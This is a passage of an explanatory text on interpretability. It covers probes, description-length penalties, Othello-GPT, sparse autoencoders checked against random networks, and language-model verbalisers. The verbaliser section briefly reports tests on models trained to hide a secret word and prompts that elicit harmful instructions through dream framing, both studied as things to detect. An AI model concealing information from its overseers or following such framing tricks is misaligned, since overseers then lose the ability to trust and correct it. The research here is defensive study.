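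A small example shows how a network's layer can do the same. Suppose two activations are each +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and the label is 1 when they differ. Together they determine the label, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But neither activation alone predicts the label, and a linear probe minimizes its loss by giving both labels a probability of 50%, so the usable information for linear probes is zero. If the next layer computes the product of the two activations, a linear probe can read the label from it, and the usable information rises to 1 bit. An MLP probe would find the full bit in the earlier layer by computing the product itself.

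Usable information is never negative, and it is zero when the activations and labels are independent. Researchers have to estimate it from a limited number of examples. Xu and colleagues bound the estimation error using the family's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the family can fit random labels on a data set of a given size. The bound typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as many. A larger family needs more examples for the same precision.

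Usable information restricts the decoder to a family V, whereas description length penalises the decoder's complexity. Any decoder in V can be used without penalty, including a linear probe with 4,096 finely tuned weights. Usable information therefore doesn't protect against memorised word labels if V contains probes that can store them. An untrained network can also have plenty of usable information, so the researcher still needs the memorised-label and untrained-network baselines. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version, which measures the information usable beyond some second variable. For parts of speech, that variable could be the word itself, which would leave only what the activations add through context.

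### Fixing a target loss

Ease of extraction also depends on how many labelled examples the probe gets. The online code, which adds up a probe's loss as it trains on more and more labels, ranked ELMo's layers differently with 461 examples than with 474,838. Whitney and colleagues explain such reversals with a curve of the probe's loss against the number of labels. Accuracy on held-out data corresponds to one point on this curve. Mutual information corresponds to the far end, where the probe has unlimited data, and the online code is the area under the curve up to the size of the data set. If the curves for two representations cross, changing the size of the data set can change which one ranks higher.

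Their surplus description length is the area between the curve and the target loss. They also propose a simpler measure, the number of labels the probe needs to reach the target.

On handwritten digits, they compared the raw pixels with activations from two networks, a classifier trained on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 and an autoencoder trained to reproduce the digits. With 60 labelled digits, the autoencoder's activations had the shortest online code, 24% shorter than the classifier's, but with 31,936 the classifier's code was less than half as long as the autoencoder's. No probe reached a loss of 0.1 with 60 digits, so the measures that use this target could not rank the three representations. With the larger set, probes reached the target after 3,395 labels on the classifier's activations and after all 31,936 on the raw pixels, but never on the autoencoder's activations.

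Setting a target loss can also make differences between representations clearer when the code is long. For part-of-speech tagging with 474,838 examples, the online code for ELMo's second layer was 24% longer than for its first. The second layer's surplus above a loss of 0.1 was about two and a half times the first's, because the surplus excludes most of the code length that both layers add after their probes have nearly stopped improving.

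The choice of target can still decide which set of activations has the smaller surplus. In the earlier example, one set holds a noisy copy of the label, and the other holds a raw string of bits from which a probe can work out the label by learning a hidden rule. If the copy is wrong 10% of the time, its lowest possible loss is 0.47 bits per label. With a string of 100 bits, a probe that solves for the rule exactly needs about 100 labels and is close to guessing until then. At a target of 0.5 bits, the noisy copy has almost no surplus and the raw string has about 50 bits. At a target of 0.1, the raw string has about 90 bits, while the noisy copy never reaches the target, so its surplus grows without limit.

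Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw input and using its validation loss as the target, which guarantees that the target is attainable. This suits comparing how useful representations are. It needs more care when looking for false findings, because a strict target can favour the raw input when the probe is able to compute the concept itself. Reporting the surplus at two or three targets would expose this. Whitney and colleagues acknowledge that the result also depends on the probe and its training settings.

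### Othello-GPT and the cost of too strict a family

A narrow family of decoders reduces the risk of attributing a concept to a network when the probe computed it, but it can also miss a concept that the network represents. The best-known example is a small language model trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model saw only sequences of moves such as "A4", never the board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy.

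They then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. These were the lowest error rates in any layer, in per cent:

| Probe | Trained model | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20.4 | 26.7 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 1.7 | 25.4 |

A probe that always answered "empty" would have an error rate of about 47%. The linear probe did barely better on the trained model than on the untrained one, so the team concluded that the model did not represent the board in a simple linear form, if it represented the board at all. The MLP probe's success probably did not come from the probe alone, because the same kind of probe failed on the untrained model.

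The fault lay in the labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same model for whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. These are their best accuracies in any layer, in per cent:

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0 |
| MLP | black, white, empty | 98.7 |
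| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6 |

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found almost the same pattern in a model they trained separately. Linear probes were about 75% accurate for colours and up to 99.5% accurate for "mine" and "yours".

The reason is the same as in the example with two activations. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or if it is "yours" and white is to move. Its colour therefore depends on whether two facts match, which the MLP can compute but a linear probe can't, even if it can read each fact separately.

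The missing step is to swap the labels "mine" and "yours" on every other move. A decoder that adds this step to the linear probe for those labels is only a few bits longer than the probe, but limiting the family to linear probes ruled it out. A wider family, with size measured by code length, would have allowed it with a small added penalty.

An intervention supported the new labels. Nanda and colleagues changed the model's activations along the "mine" or "yours" direction to flip a disc, then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. The change reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. The earlier, more complicated method based on the MLP probe had reached 0.12, so the first team's probe had found a real representation and was wrong mainly about its form.

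But a linear readout doesn't guarantee that a network uses the concept. Hazineh and colleagues could also read "mine" and "yours" from a one-layer model, but changing its activations did not have the expected effect on its moves. In the eight-layer model, changes to the last two layers had no effect, although the probes were most accurate there.

The second study's untrained baseline should be treated with caution because its accuracies are only 34% to 37%, well below what a probe would get by always answering "empty". The first study's linear probes on an untrained model were right more than 71% of the time. The jump from 75.0% to 99.6% doesn't depend on this baseline, because both figures come from the same trained model.

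A failed simple probe can therefore mean that the researcher chose the wrong concept. Nanda and colleagues call this danger "projecting our preconceptions". For example, a model that computes gravity may more naturally store the square of a distance than the distance itself, and whether that counts as a linear representation depends on which quantity the researcher names. Renaming concepts is also risky, because a complicated enough relabelling can do everything a decoder does. The rule that converts one set of labels into another should therefore count towards the decoder's length. Swapping two labels on alternate moves would add little to that length, whereas a separate rule for every word would add a lot.

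### A procedure for choosing and reporting

1. Fix the family and the prior before seeing any results. This includes the training settings, the way of standardising the activations and the largest size the comparison will cover. It is sensible to include both linear probes and small MLPs, since Othello-GPT shows what a linear family can miss. If the probe has trainable word vectors, count them as part of its size.

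2. Report curves. One should show the best accuracy at each decoder size, and another the loss at each number of labels. Put the untrained network and a fixed random vector for each word on the same axes. If the report also gives a surplus description length, it should state the target loss and show the result for at least one other target.

3. Repeat the measurement under a second prior that differs in a way that could matter. If the first prior favours weights of zero, the second might be a normal prior that treats all directions alike. If the ranking of two networks reverses, the data don't settle which one makes the concept easier to read. A researcher who wants a single figure can give each prior half the total probability, which makes any decoder at most 1 bit longer than under the better of the two.

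4. If only the MLP succeeds, look for a simple relabelling that would let a linear probe succeed too. Test it on fresh data, and add log2 M bits for a choice among M relabellings.

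## Searching for concepts without labels, using sparse autoencoders

A researcher who uses probes has to choose the labels first and may choose badly, as happened with the black and white discs of Othello-GPT. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a set of directions from the activations alone. A person or a language model then names each direction after looking at the texts on which it is active. This method can find concepts that nobody thought to label, but a plausible name is often easy to find even when the network has learned nothing.

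### How an SAE works

SAEs rely on the superposition hypothesis. This is the idea that a network can represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, by giving each concept a direction and using only a few directions at a time. The SAE's encoder turns an activation vector x into a long list of numbers z, most of them zero:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc).

The decoder rebuilds the activations by adding up directions from a dictionary:

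x̂ = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … + z_D d_D + b_dec.

The list z is the sparse code, and L0 is the number of its entries that are not zero. Researchers call each entry z_j, together with its direction d_j, a latent. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to reduce

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of |z_j|).

The first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second penalises a code with many or large entries. Newer designs control sparsity more directly. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest entries for each token, a BatchTopK SAE keeps the largest entries across a batch of tokens, and a JumpReLU SAE learns the threshold below which an entry becomes zero. The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for always predicting the average activation.

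Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model whose activations have 2,304 dimensions. Nobody can inspect that many latents by hand, so language models do most of the naming. For each latent they sampled, Korznikov and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 texts that most activated the latent and asked for a short description. A separate GPT-4o-mini then received the description and 100 texts, and had to pick out the half that activated the latent. Its accuracy is the latent's interpretability score.

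*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapts this kind of scoring to images. A captioning model describes each patch of an image, and a language model names the latent from the captions and activations of five images. A language model then predicts the latent's activation on each patch of ten other images, half of them chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Across several vision networks, this score did not correlate with standard SAE measures such as reconstruction and sparsity, and those measures did not correlate with one another.

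All these scores test whether a description predicts when a latent is active. A latent that responds only to the word "small" can get a perfect score, even though such a latent could come from any network that gives "small" its own vector, including an untrained one.

### What a sparse code leaves uncounted

An SAE's loss looks like a complexity penalty, but it applies to the code for each token and not to the dictionary. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat the SAE as a way of sending activations to someone else. If the receiver already has the dictionary, the sender has to say only which latents are active and how strongly. With D latents in the dictionary and B bits for each non-zero value, this takes at most about

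L0 × (B + log2 D) bits per token.

One public SAE for GPT-2 has 25,000 latents, of which about 65 are active at a time. Each active latent takes about 21.6 bits to send, 14.6 to identify it and 7 for its value, so the SAE's code takes about 1,405 bits per token. Sending GPT-2's 768 activations directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. The comparison slightly favours the SAE because it reproduces only 93% of the variance.

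Suppose the dictionary stored 100 million training activations, each as its own direction. Every code would have a single active latent, which would take about 27 bits to identify. The formula gives 34 bits per token, about a fortieth of the ordinary SAE's length, with almost perfect reconstruction. This dictionary would rank first under a penalty on sparsity alone, but it is only a copy of the data. As with a probe that fits coin tosses, the problem shows up on held-out data, because new activations are not in the dictionary.

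Ayonrinde and colleagues consider a more extreme dictionary that covers every possible text of 128 tokens, and give its code length as 13,993 bits per token. This seems to be an arithmetic error. Choosing an entry takes 1,999 bits, and their formula adds 7 bits to that, for a total of 2,006, but they apparently multiplied by 7 instead. With the corrected figure, the ordinary SAE still has the shorter code, but by a much smaller margin.

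Their definition of description length includes the dictionary, but they then leave it out because its length stays fixed while the codes keep adding up as the data set grows. This is reasonable for large data sets. The textbook estimate used earlier for probes is half of log2 n bits per number, so the 19.2 million numbers in the GPT-2 dictionary take about 255 million bits for 100 million tokens. That adds only 2.6 bits per token to the 1,405 for the codes. With 100,000 tokens, the dictionary would add about 1,600 bits per token, more than the codes themselves.

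In earlier work on image patches, *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (Ramírez and Sapiro, 2011) counts the bits for the dictionary as well as those for the reconstruction errors and the sparse codes. A dictionary of p directions with m numbers each takes about (mp / 2) × log2 n bits for n examples, plus a term that favours smooth directions, since neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. The method can choose the number of directions by minimising the total number of bits. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) uses a rougher penalty, which grows with the largest coefficient a direction receives. A direction never used adds nothing, but the penalty does not count the bits in the direction itself.

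Penalizing the dictionary's complexity discourages an SAE from storing its training data. At the scale of current SAEs, the penalty is too small to have much other effect, and it would not show whether the network had learned anything.

### SAEs on networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this directly by training SAEs on randomised networks. They posted the work in January 2025, and the final version appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They used Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each:

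- the trained network;
- the network at "step 0", with the weights from which its training started;
- a network with all its weights redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix;
- the same, except that it kept the trained word embeddings and the final matrix that turns activations into predictions;
- a control, which kept all the trained weights but received a new random vector for every token, so that "small" had a different vector each time it appeared.

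They trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents on 100 million tokens and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model name 100 latents from each. To score a name, they marked tokens in a set of texts and asked the Llama model in which texts the marked tokens had activated the latent. The score is the chance that the model ranks a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

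For the largest network, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Explained variance and other standard measures were broadly similar for the trained and randomised networks. Training the SAEs on a billion tokens did not change the pattern in the two network sizes where the team tried it. On a billion-parameter network, even a deliberately poor SAE with a tiny dictionary and four active latents got similar interpretability scores, but its reconstructions were clearly worse.

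The scores separated trained from random networks in some settings. Randomised versions of the smallest networks scored relatively low, and the gap narrowed as the networks grew. This fits earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, who found a clear difference for one-layer networks. Step-0 networks differed more from trained ones than the redrawn networks did, possibly because training changes the size of the weights and the redrawn networks kept the trained size. A gap measured only against step-0 weights may therefore come partly from weight size. Heap and colleagues also point to work on chess, where SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that words and their meanings are sparse in text, while a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be.

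The latents in the randomised and step-0 networks differed in kind from those in the trained network. In one randomised network, a latent at layer 28 was active on the token "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov". In a step-0 network, a latent was active on "trainers", whether the word meant tennis coaches or running shoes. In the trained network, a latent at layer 8 was active on words in phrases about economic development.

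To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues calculated what share of each latent's total activation fell on each distinct token, then computed the entropy of those shares. A latent active on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained networks, the average entropy rose in later layers. In randomised networks, it tended to stay low, and latents with higher entropy generally had worse descriptions. Only the trained networks had latents that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. These latents don't stand out in the average interpretability score, because a latent for "lat" counts as much as one for economic development.

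A random network may have such tidy latents because text is already sparse and random layers preserve this. If an activation vector is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives WDz, which has the same sparse code z and a new dictionary WD. An SAE can find the new dictionary as easily as the old one. Another possible explanation is that random layers create sparse structure themselves. Heap and colleagues made artificial vectors by combining about 5 of 512 directions at a time in 256 dimensions, and compared them with unstructured Gaussian noise. SAEs compressed the artificial vectors much better than the noise. After both had passed through a small random network, the difference nearly disappeared, so the outputs were fairly sparse regardless of the input.

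They leave open which effect matters more in language models. In the control, where tokens had no consistent vectors, the latents were almost impossible to name, which suggests that sparse structure alone does not make latents easy to name. But the control's layers had trained weights, so it does not test what random layers do to unstructured input.

### Random directions in a trained network

Heap and colleagues randomised the network and trained the SAE as usual. Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained network and fixed parts of the SAE at random values. Before that, they checked whether SAEs recover the right directions when those directions are already known.

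They generated artificial activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 known directions, of which 20 were active on average. They gave four types of SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity, and counted a direction as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When all directions were equally common, the BatchTopK SAE recovered 3 of the 3,200, although it explained about 67% of the variance, while the TopK SAE recovered 99.9%. In a more realistic version, where some directions were thousands of times as common as others, all four types explained 71% of the variance. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and a nested design called Matryoshka recovered 7% to 9% of the directions, and TopK recovered 43%. In each case, most of the recovered directions were among the most common. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the directions that generated the data.

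For real activations, where nobody knows the true directions, the team used three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder.** The dictionary consists of random directions that never change. The encoder learns which of them to use for each token.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each direction starts at random and may move, but its cosine similarity with its starting point has to stay at or above 0.8.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's weights are random, which largely determines the texts on which each latent is active. The SAE learns only the thresholds and the dictionary.

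The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active latents. Sparse probing picks the single latent that best separates examples of a concept, such as a profession or a language, and measures how accurately it predicts the concept. Causal editing changes latents to alter one fact, such as moving Paris from France to Japan, and checks whether other facts, such as the language people speak in Paris, stay the same.

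| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The study's summary compares the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each measure. The 0.69 for sparse probing is the frozen decoder's score, and the 0.73 for causal editing is the soft-frozen decoder's. On interpretability, the trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen decoder about 0.87. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure, and the frozen decoder did much worse at causal editing.

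Across two layers of Gemma and one of a Llama model, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing, and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Each comparison used only three random seeds, so finding no significant difference is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

The soft-frozen decoder can also learn a great deal about a concept despite its random starting point, so the fully frozen decoder is the stricter test. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given concept's direction has almost no chance of lying within the permitted distance of any random starting point, but a latent can be useful without pointing exactly at the concept. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a concept at right angles to that point. By comparison, two random directions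 in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02.

The sparse probing result is harder to dismiss, because a dictionary of random directions came within 0.03 of a learned one. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to chance, since some of tens of thousands of latents will correlate with any concept. After correcting for the search, chance seems to be only part of the reason. Choosing one latent out of 73,728 takes 16 bits, whereas predicting 1,000 balanced labels with 70% accuracy saves about 119. The random latents probably carry real information about the concept, because a trained network's activations contain so much of it that many directions correlate with the concept. If so, the concept is present, but it is a mistake to treat the particular direction as the network's own unit of representation.

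### Choosing an SAE by description length

Ayonrinde and colleagues propose description length as a better guide than sparsity for choosing among SAEs. The researcher sets the largest reconstruction error she will accept and trains SAEs of different sizes and sparsities that meet it. She rounds the values in each SAE's codes as coarsely as the error limit allows. She then computes the entropy of each latent's rounded values, including the zeros, and adds up the entropies for each SAE. She chooses the SAE with the smallest total, which doesn't include the description length of the dictionary.

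One experiment compared SAEs that had the same error on test images of handwritten digits. SAEs with few active latents and large dictionaries learned whole digits that resembled training examples, while those with many active latents learned small fragments. The SAE that encoded the images in the fewest bits was between these extremes, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. A researcher who minimised L0, the number of active latents per image, would have chosen an SAE that learned whole digits.

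Description length can also limit needless splitting of concepts. Suppose two properties, A and B, each occur independently in 10% of tokens. An SAE with one latent for each has an average L0 of 0.20 and a code of 0.938 bits per token. Using separate latents for "A only", "B only" and "both" lowers L0 to 0.19 but lengthens the code to 0.954 bits, so choosing the SAE with the shorter code avoids a split that sparsity would favour. If A and B occurred together in 9% of tokens, the split would shorten the code to about 0.60 bits, which would justify a latent for "both".

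Ayonrinde and colleagues did not test whether the score separates trained networks from random ones. The simple formula could not have separated them in the experiments of Heap and colleagues, who used the same dictionary size and number of active latents for every version of a network. For the largest Pythia network, with 262,144 latents and 32 active, the formula gives 800 bits per token at 7 bits per value, whatever the weights. Any difference would have to appear in the reconstruction error, which was broadly similar across versions. The formula also gives the same length, about 373 bits, to all four SAEs on Korznikov and colleagues' more realistic artificial data, although one recovered about five times as many true directions as the others.

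The entropy version might detect a difference, since it depends on how often each latent is active and at what values. But the untrained network could easily have the shorter code, because its latents mostly follow individual tokens, while a trained network's activations also reflect context, which may take extra bits to describe. A short code would then indicate simple activations rather than learning. A researcher could test this by comparing the trained network's code length with those of several randomised networks, with the permitted error fixed as a share of the variance so that differences in scale don't matter.

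### SAE latents compared with plain probes

Latents can also be used as inputs to a probe, so they can be checked against labels. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or happy tweets, mostly using the language model Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a linear probe on them. They compared these SAE probes with five kinds of probe trained on the ordinary activations, including linear probes and MLPs.

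To avoid picking the winner on the test data, the team chose the method that did best on validation data for each task and then recorded its test score. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plenty of data, the SAE probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average score. Including them did not help with scarce data or unbalanced classes either. In direct comparisons with a plain linear probe, the SAE probe did no better when some labels were wrong, and it often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts.

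The choice of baseline greatly affected how often SAE probes won. When an SAE probe could use a latent's highest activation anywhere in the text and the plain probes used only the last token, SAE probes won on 19.6% of tasks. This fell to 8.7% after the team also gave the plain probes a way to combine tokens.

These results matter for using size penalties to prevent false findings, because SAE probes can be very short. The SAE's training uses no labels, so sender and receiver can agree on it in advance. Specifying 16 of its 131,072 latents then takes about 228 bits, and their weights add roughly 80 bits for 1,024 examples. By the same rough estimate, a linear probe on all 3,584 activations takes nearly 18,000 bits. The bound on chance findings still holds, but the encoder, with some 470 million weights, does part of the computation without adding to the probe's length, much like a dictionary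 built into a programming language. The SAE probe was also no more reliable than the linear probe, despite being shorter.

Individual latents also had misleading names. One separated Italian subjects from others with a score of 0.989, where guessing gives 0.5, yet its automatically generated description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another seemed to represent living rooms and scored 0.99 on English text, but it scored 0.64 on French translations and was not active on the French phrase for "living room". A third distinguished ChatGPT's text from human text with a score of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. In that data set, machine-written texts more often ended in a full stop and human ones in a space. The researchers also found this flaw in the data by using a plain probe.

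### Before naming a direction as a concept

The easiest check is to list the tokens on which the latent is active. If one token accounts for nearly all its activation, the latent should be named after that token, and a claim that it represents a meaning needs more evidence. If the latent responds to many tokens, the tester should write texts that express the concept in other words or another language, and texts that use the typical words in another sense. For example, a latent for living rooms should respond to a French description of one. She should also include texts drawn at random from the latent's whole range of activity, since the strongest examples can make it look more specific to the concept than it is. If she picked the latent from a large dictionary because it fitted her concept, she must test it only on texts she didn't use to pick it.

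She should then train the same kind of SAE on randomised copies of the network, as in the general test against untrained networks, and name their latents with the same language model and prompts. The copies should keep the scale of the trained weights, and some should keep the trained word embeddings if the claim is about context. A single latent has no exact counterpart in another network, so she has to compare groups of latents. She should measure the share of latents in the random networks that have at least as high an interpretability score as the latent she named and respond to at least as wide a range of tokens. If that share is substantial, the name is weak evidence about what the network learned.

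A frozen-decoder SAE on the trained network tests a different claim, that the direction the SAE learned predicts the concept better than random directions do. If the best random direction predicts the concept as well on new text, a researcher can say that the activations contain the concept, but not that the SAE found the network's own way of representing it. A linear probe trained on the same labels shows whether the SAE was needed. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three of their baselines with the same data and settings, and repeating the comparison with several seeds. Each SAE took them about 12 hours to train on one A100 graphics processor, so training one on each of 20 randomised networks would take about 240 hours for a single layer.

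To claim that the network uses the concept, the tester also has to change the latent and measure the effect on the network's output. She should make the same change to latents from the frozen-decoder and soft-frozen SAEs, because soft-frozen SAEs scored as well as fully trained ones on causal editing at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

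## Language models used as decoders

A verbaliser is a language model that receives another model's activations and describes them or answers questions about them. It produces the words itself, whereas somebody still has to name the directions a sparse autoencoder finds. A researcher can therefore ask about things for which she has no labels and no probe. But verbalisers are also the largest decoders in use. Their billions of weights contain a great deal of knowledge about the world, so they can often give a plausible answer from very little information about the input.

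### How verbalisers work

A language model used to decode activations is called a verbaliser. A researcher puts a placeholder token in its prompt and replaces that token's vector with an activation from the network under study, called the target. The rest of the prompt is ordinary text, such as a question about the activation. The verbaliser is usually a copy of the target. Patchscopes, an early method, uses the copy unchanged, while LatentQA fine-tunes it on questions and answers about activations.

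Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained LatentQA verbalisers on more varied data. Their prompt gives the layer number, one placeholder for each activation and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, they add each activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder, rescaled to the same length:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖.

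Because the target's activations are rescaled, dividing them by 10 makes no difference to the oracle. The training data held about a million examples, or 65 million tokens. Some were questions about instructions the target had received, and some were yes-or-no questions from seven classification data sets. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens of the text before or after the activations. The targets included open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Each oracle was a copy of its target with a small set of extra trainable weights, called a LoRA adapter.

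The hardest tests used target models trained to conceal information. In one, each of 20 versions of the language model Gemma-2-9B was trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Across four tasks of this general kind, the oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three.

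An activation oracle needs a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed this requirement. Their team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, trained two language models together. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a description z of up to about 500 tokens, and the reconstructor turns z back into an activation. Training reduces the average of

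‖h − reconstruction from z‖²,

using reinforcement learning for the verbaliser. Both models start as copies of the target, though the reconstructor keeps only the lower layers. They first train on summaries of texts written by Claude Opus 4.5, because without this step some runs produced garbled text. The finished autoencoders explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations of three Claude models. In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had answered an English prompt in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, which led the team to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

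*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) puts a sparse bottleneck between the target and the verbaliser. The encoder, which is much like an SAE's, scores 32,768 directions for each token and passes on only the 16 strongest. The verbaliser, a copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama target with a LoRA adapter, uses these to answer questions. The encoder never receives the question, so it can't tailor the concepts to it. The team trained the encoder and verbaliser together on 72 million tokens of web text, with the verbaliser predicting 16 tokens from the concepts active on the 16 before them. They then froze the encoder and fine-tuned the verbaliser on questions about what the target had assumed about its user. In one test, prompts got the target to give harmful instructions by presenting them as part of a dream. The verbaliser mentioned the harmful action 50% of the time,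 compared with less than 30% for every other method.

### What to charge for the pretrained weights

A complexity penalty that counted every weight in the decoder would reject all findings, true or false. Eight billion weights at 16 bits each take 128 billion bits, while the 65 million tokens used to train an activation oracle take about 1.1 billion bits to send directly, at 17 bits per token. Even if the oracle predicted every token perfectly, sending its weights would take more than a hundred times as many bits as sending the tokens directly.

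If the description length excludes the language model's pretrained weights, almost any familiar concept has a short description. The sender and receiver agree on the model beforehand, so the sender transmits only the question. "Is this statement true?" takes about 85 bits, and a question about sarcasm or French grammar takes little more. The programming language with a built-in dictionary shortens descriptions in the same way, but on a much smaller scale.

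Leaving the language model's weights out of the complexity penalty doesn't weaken the protection against chance, because the model existed before anyone drew the labels. Choosing the wording of the question adds very little to the penalty. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two prompts for each secret-keeping task and kept the one that did better on validation data, a choice that takes 1 bit to specify. However, the penalty doesn't cover the verbaliser's own knowledge, which a researcher may mistakenly attribute to the target model.

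A compromise is to apply the complexity penalty only to the fine-tuning. A LoRA adapter changes each weight matrix by adding the product of two narrow ones. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has about 131,000 weights instead of 16.8 million. At half of log2 n bits per weight, with a million examples, the penalty is about 1.3 million bits per matrix, or a few hundred million for a whole model. Training data of a billion bits could offset that, and an online code might give a lower figure. The penalty would count against a verbaliser that memorised answers during fine-tuning, but it would not cover anything the verbaliser learned earlier. Patchscopes has no fine-tuning, so its penalty would be zero, although it can draw on everything in the pretrained model.

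Another option is to limit how much information passes from the activations to the verbaliser. In a Predictive Concept Decoder, it takes about 196 bits to specify which 16 of the 32,768 concepts are active on a token, and another 112 to give their strengths at 7 bits each. The full activation, with 4,096 numbers at the same precision, takes 28,672 bits. The 308 bits used for the concepts can still hold 18 tokens of text at 17 bits per token, so the verbaliser could in principle receive the words of the input and work out the answer itself. Descriptions from a natural-language autoencoder can hold far more. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that these descriptions can't copy the whole input, because the training texts were longer, but some do quote sentences from it.

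The bottleneck is more useful as a record of the verbaliser's input. When Huang and colleagues asked why the target had refused harmful requests, the verbaliser mentioned legal liability about half the time, whereas the target usually cited the user's safety. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that included legal contexts. That description also included full stops, so the match would be stronger evidence if the concept were rarely active on harmless requests. The evidence is better for a second example, in which the verbaliser linked the target's judgement that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 to dates. Date concepts were active in over 90% of cases, and earlier work had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects this error.

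The bottleneck can also hide real information. For one of the three kinds of trick prompt, the verbaliser mentioned the harmful action more than three times as often without the bottleneck, even though it had been trained only with it.

The most practical penalty may be a relative one, in which the researcher also gives the same language model the input text instead of the activations and compares how many bits it takes to encode the answers in each case. The model's knowledge shortens both codes, so most of its effect cancels out. Suppose 1,000 balanced yes-or-no answers take 1,000 bits under the uniform code, 420 bits with the text and 400 bits with the activations. The verbaliser saves 600 bits in total, but the activations account for only 20 of them. A 20-bit saving is still too large to attribute to chance, so it would be evidence that the activations add something, but it wouldn't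 show what they add.

Computing these lengths requires a probability for each possible answer, which a verbaliser that writes free text doesn't provide. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared ways of measuring confidence on four oracles that had to name secret words. Having the oracle score every candidate answer gave the highest accuracy and best separated right answers from wrong ones. Without a list of candidates, agreement among twenty sampled answers gave the best-calibrated confidence. Asking the oracle to state its confidence as a number gave no useful signal.

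### Answers that the input text can supply

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, made the comparison with a text-only model, though in accuracy rather than bits. By privileged information, they mean information that a researcher can get from a model's internal states but not by prompting it. They used six sets of questions from earlier work on verbalisers, such as the currency of a country that the input mentions. These are the average accuracies when target and verbaliser were the same 8-billion-parameter model:

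| Model | Input text only | LatentQA verbaliser | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Ministral | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

Neither verbaliser beat the model that had no activations. A good score on these questions shows only that the activations still contain enough of the input to answer them, though earlier studies had used the questions as evidence that verbalisers work.

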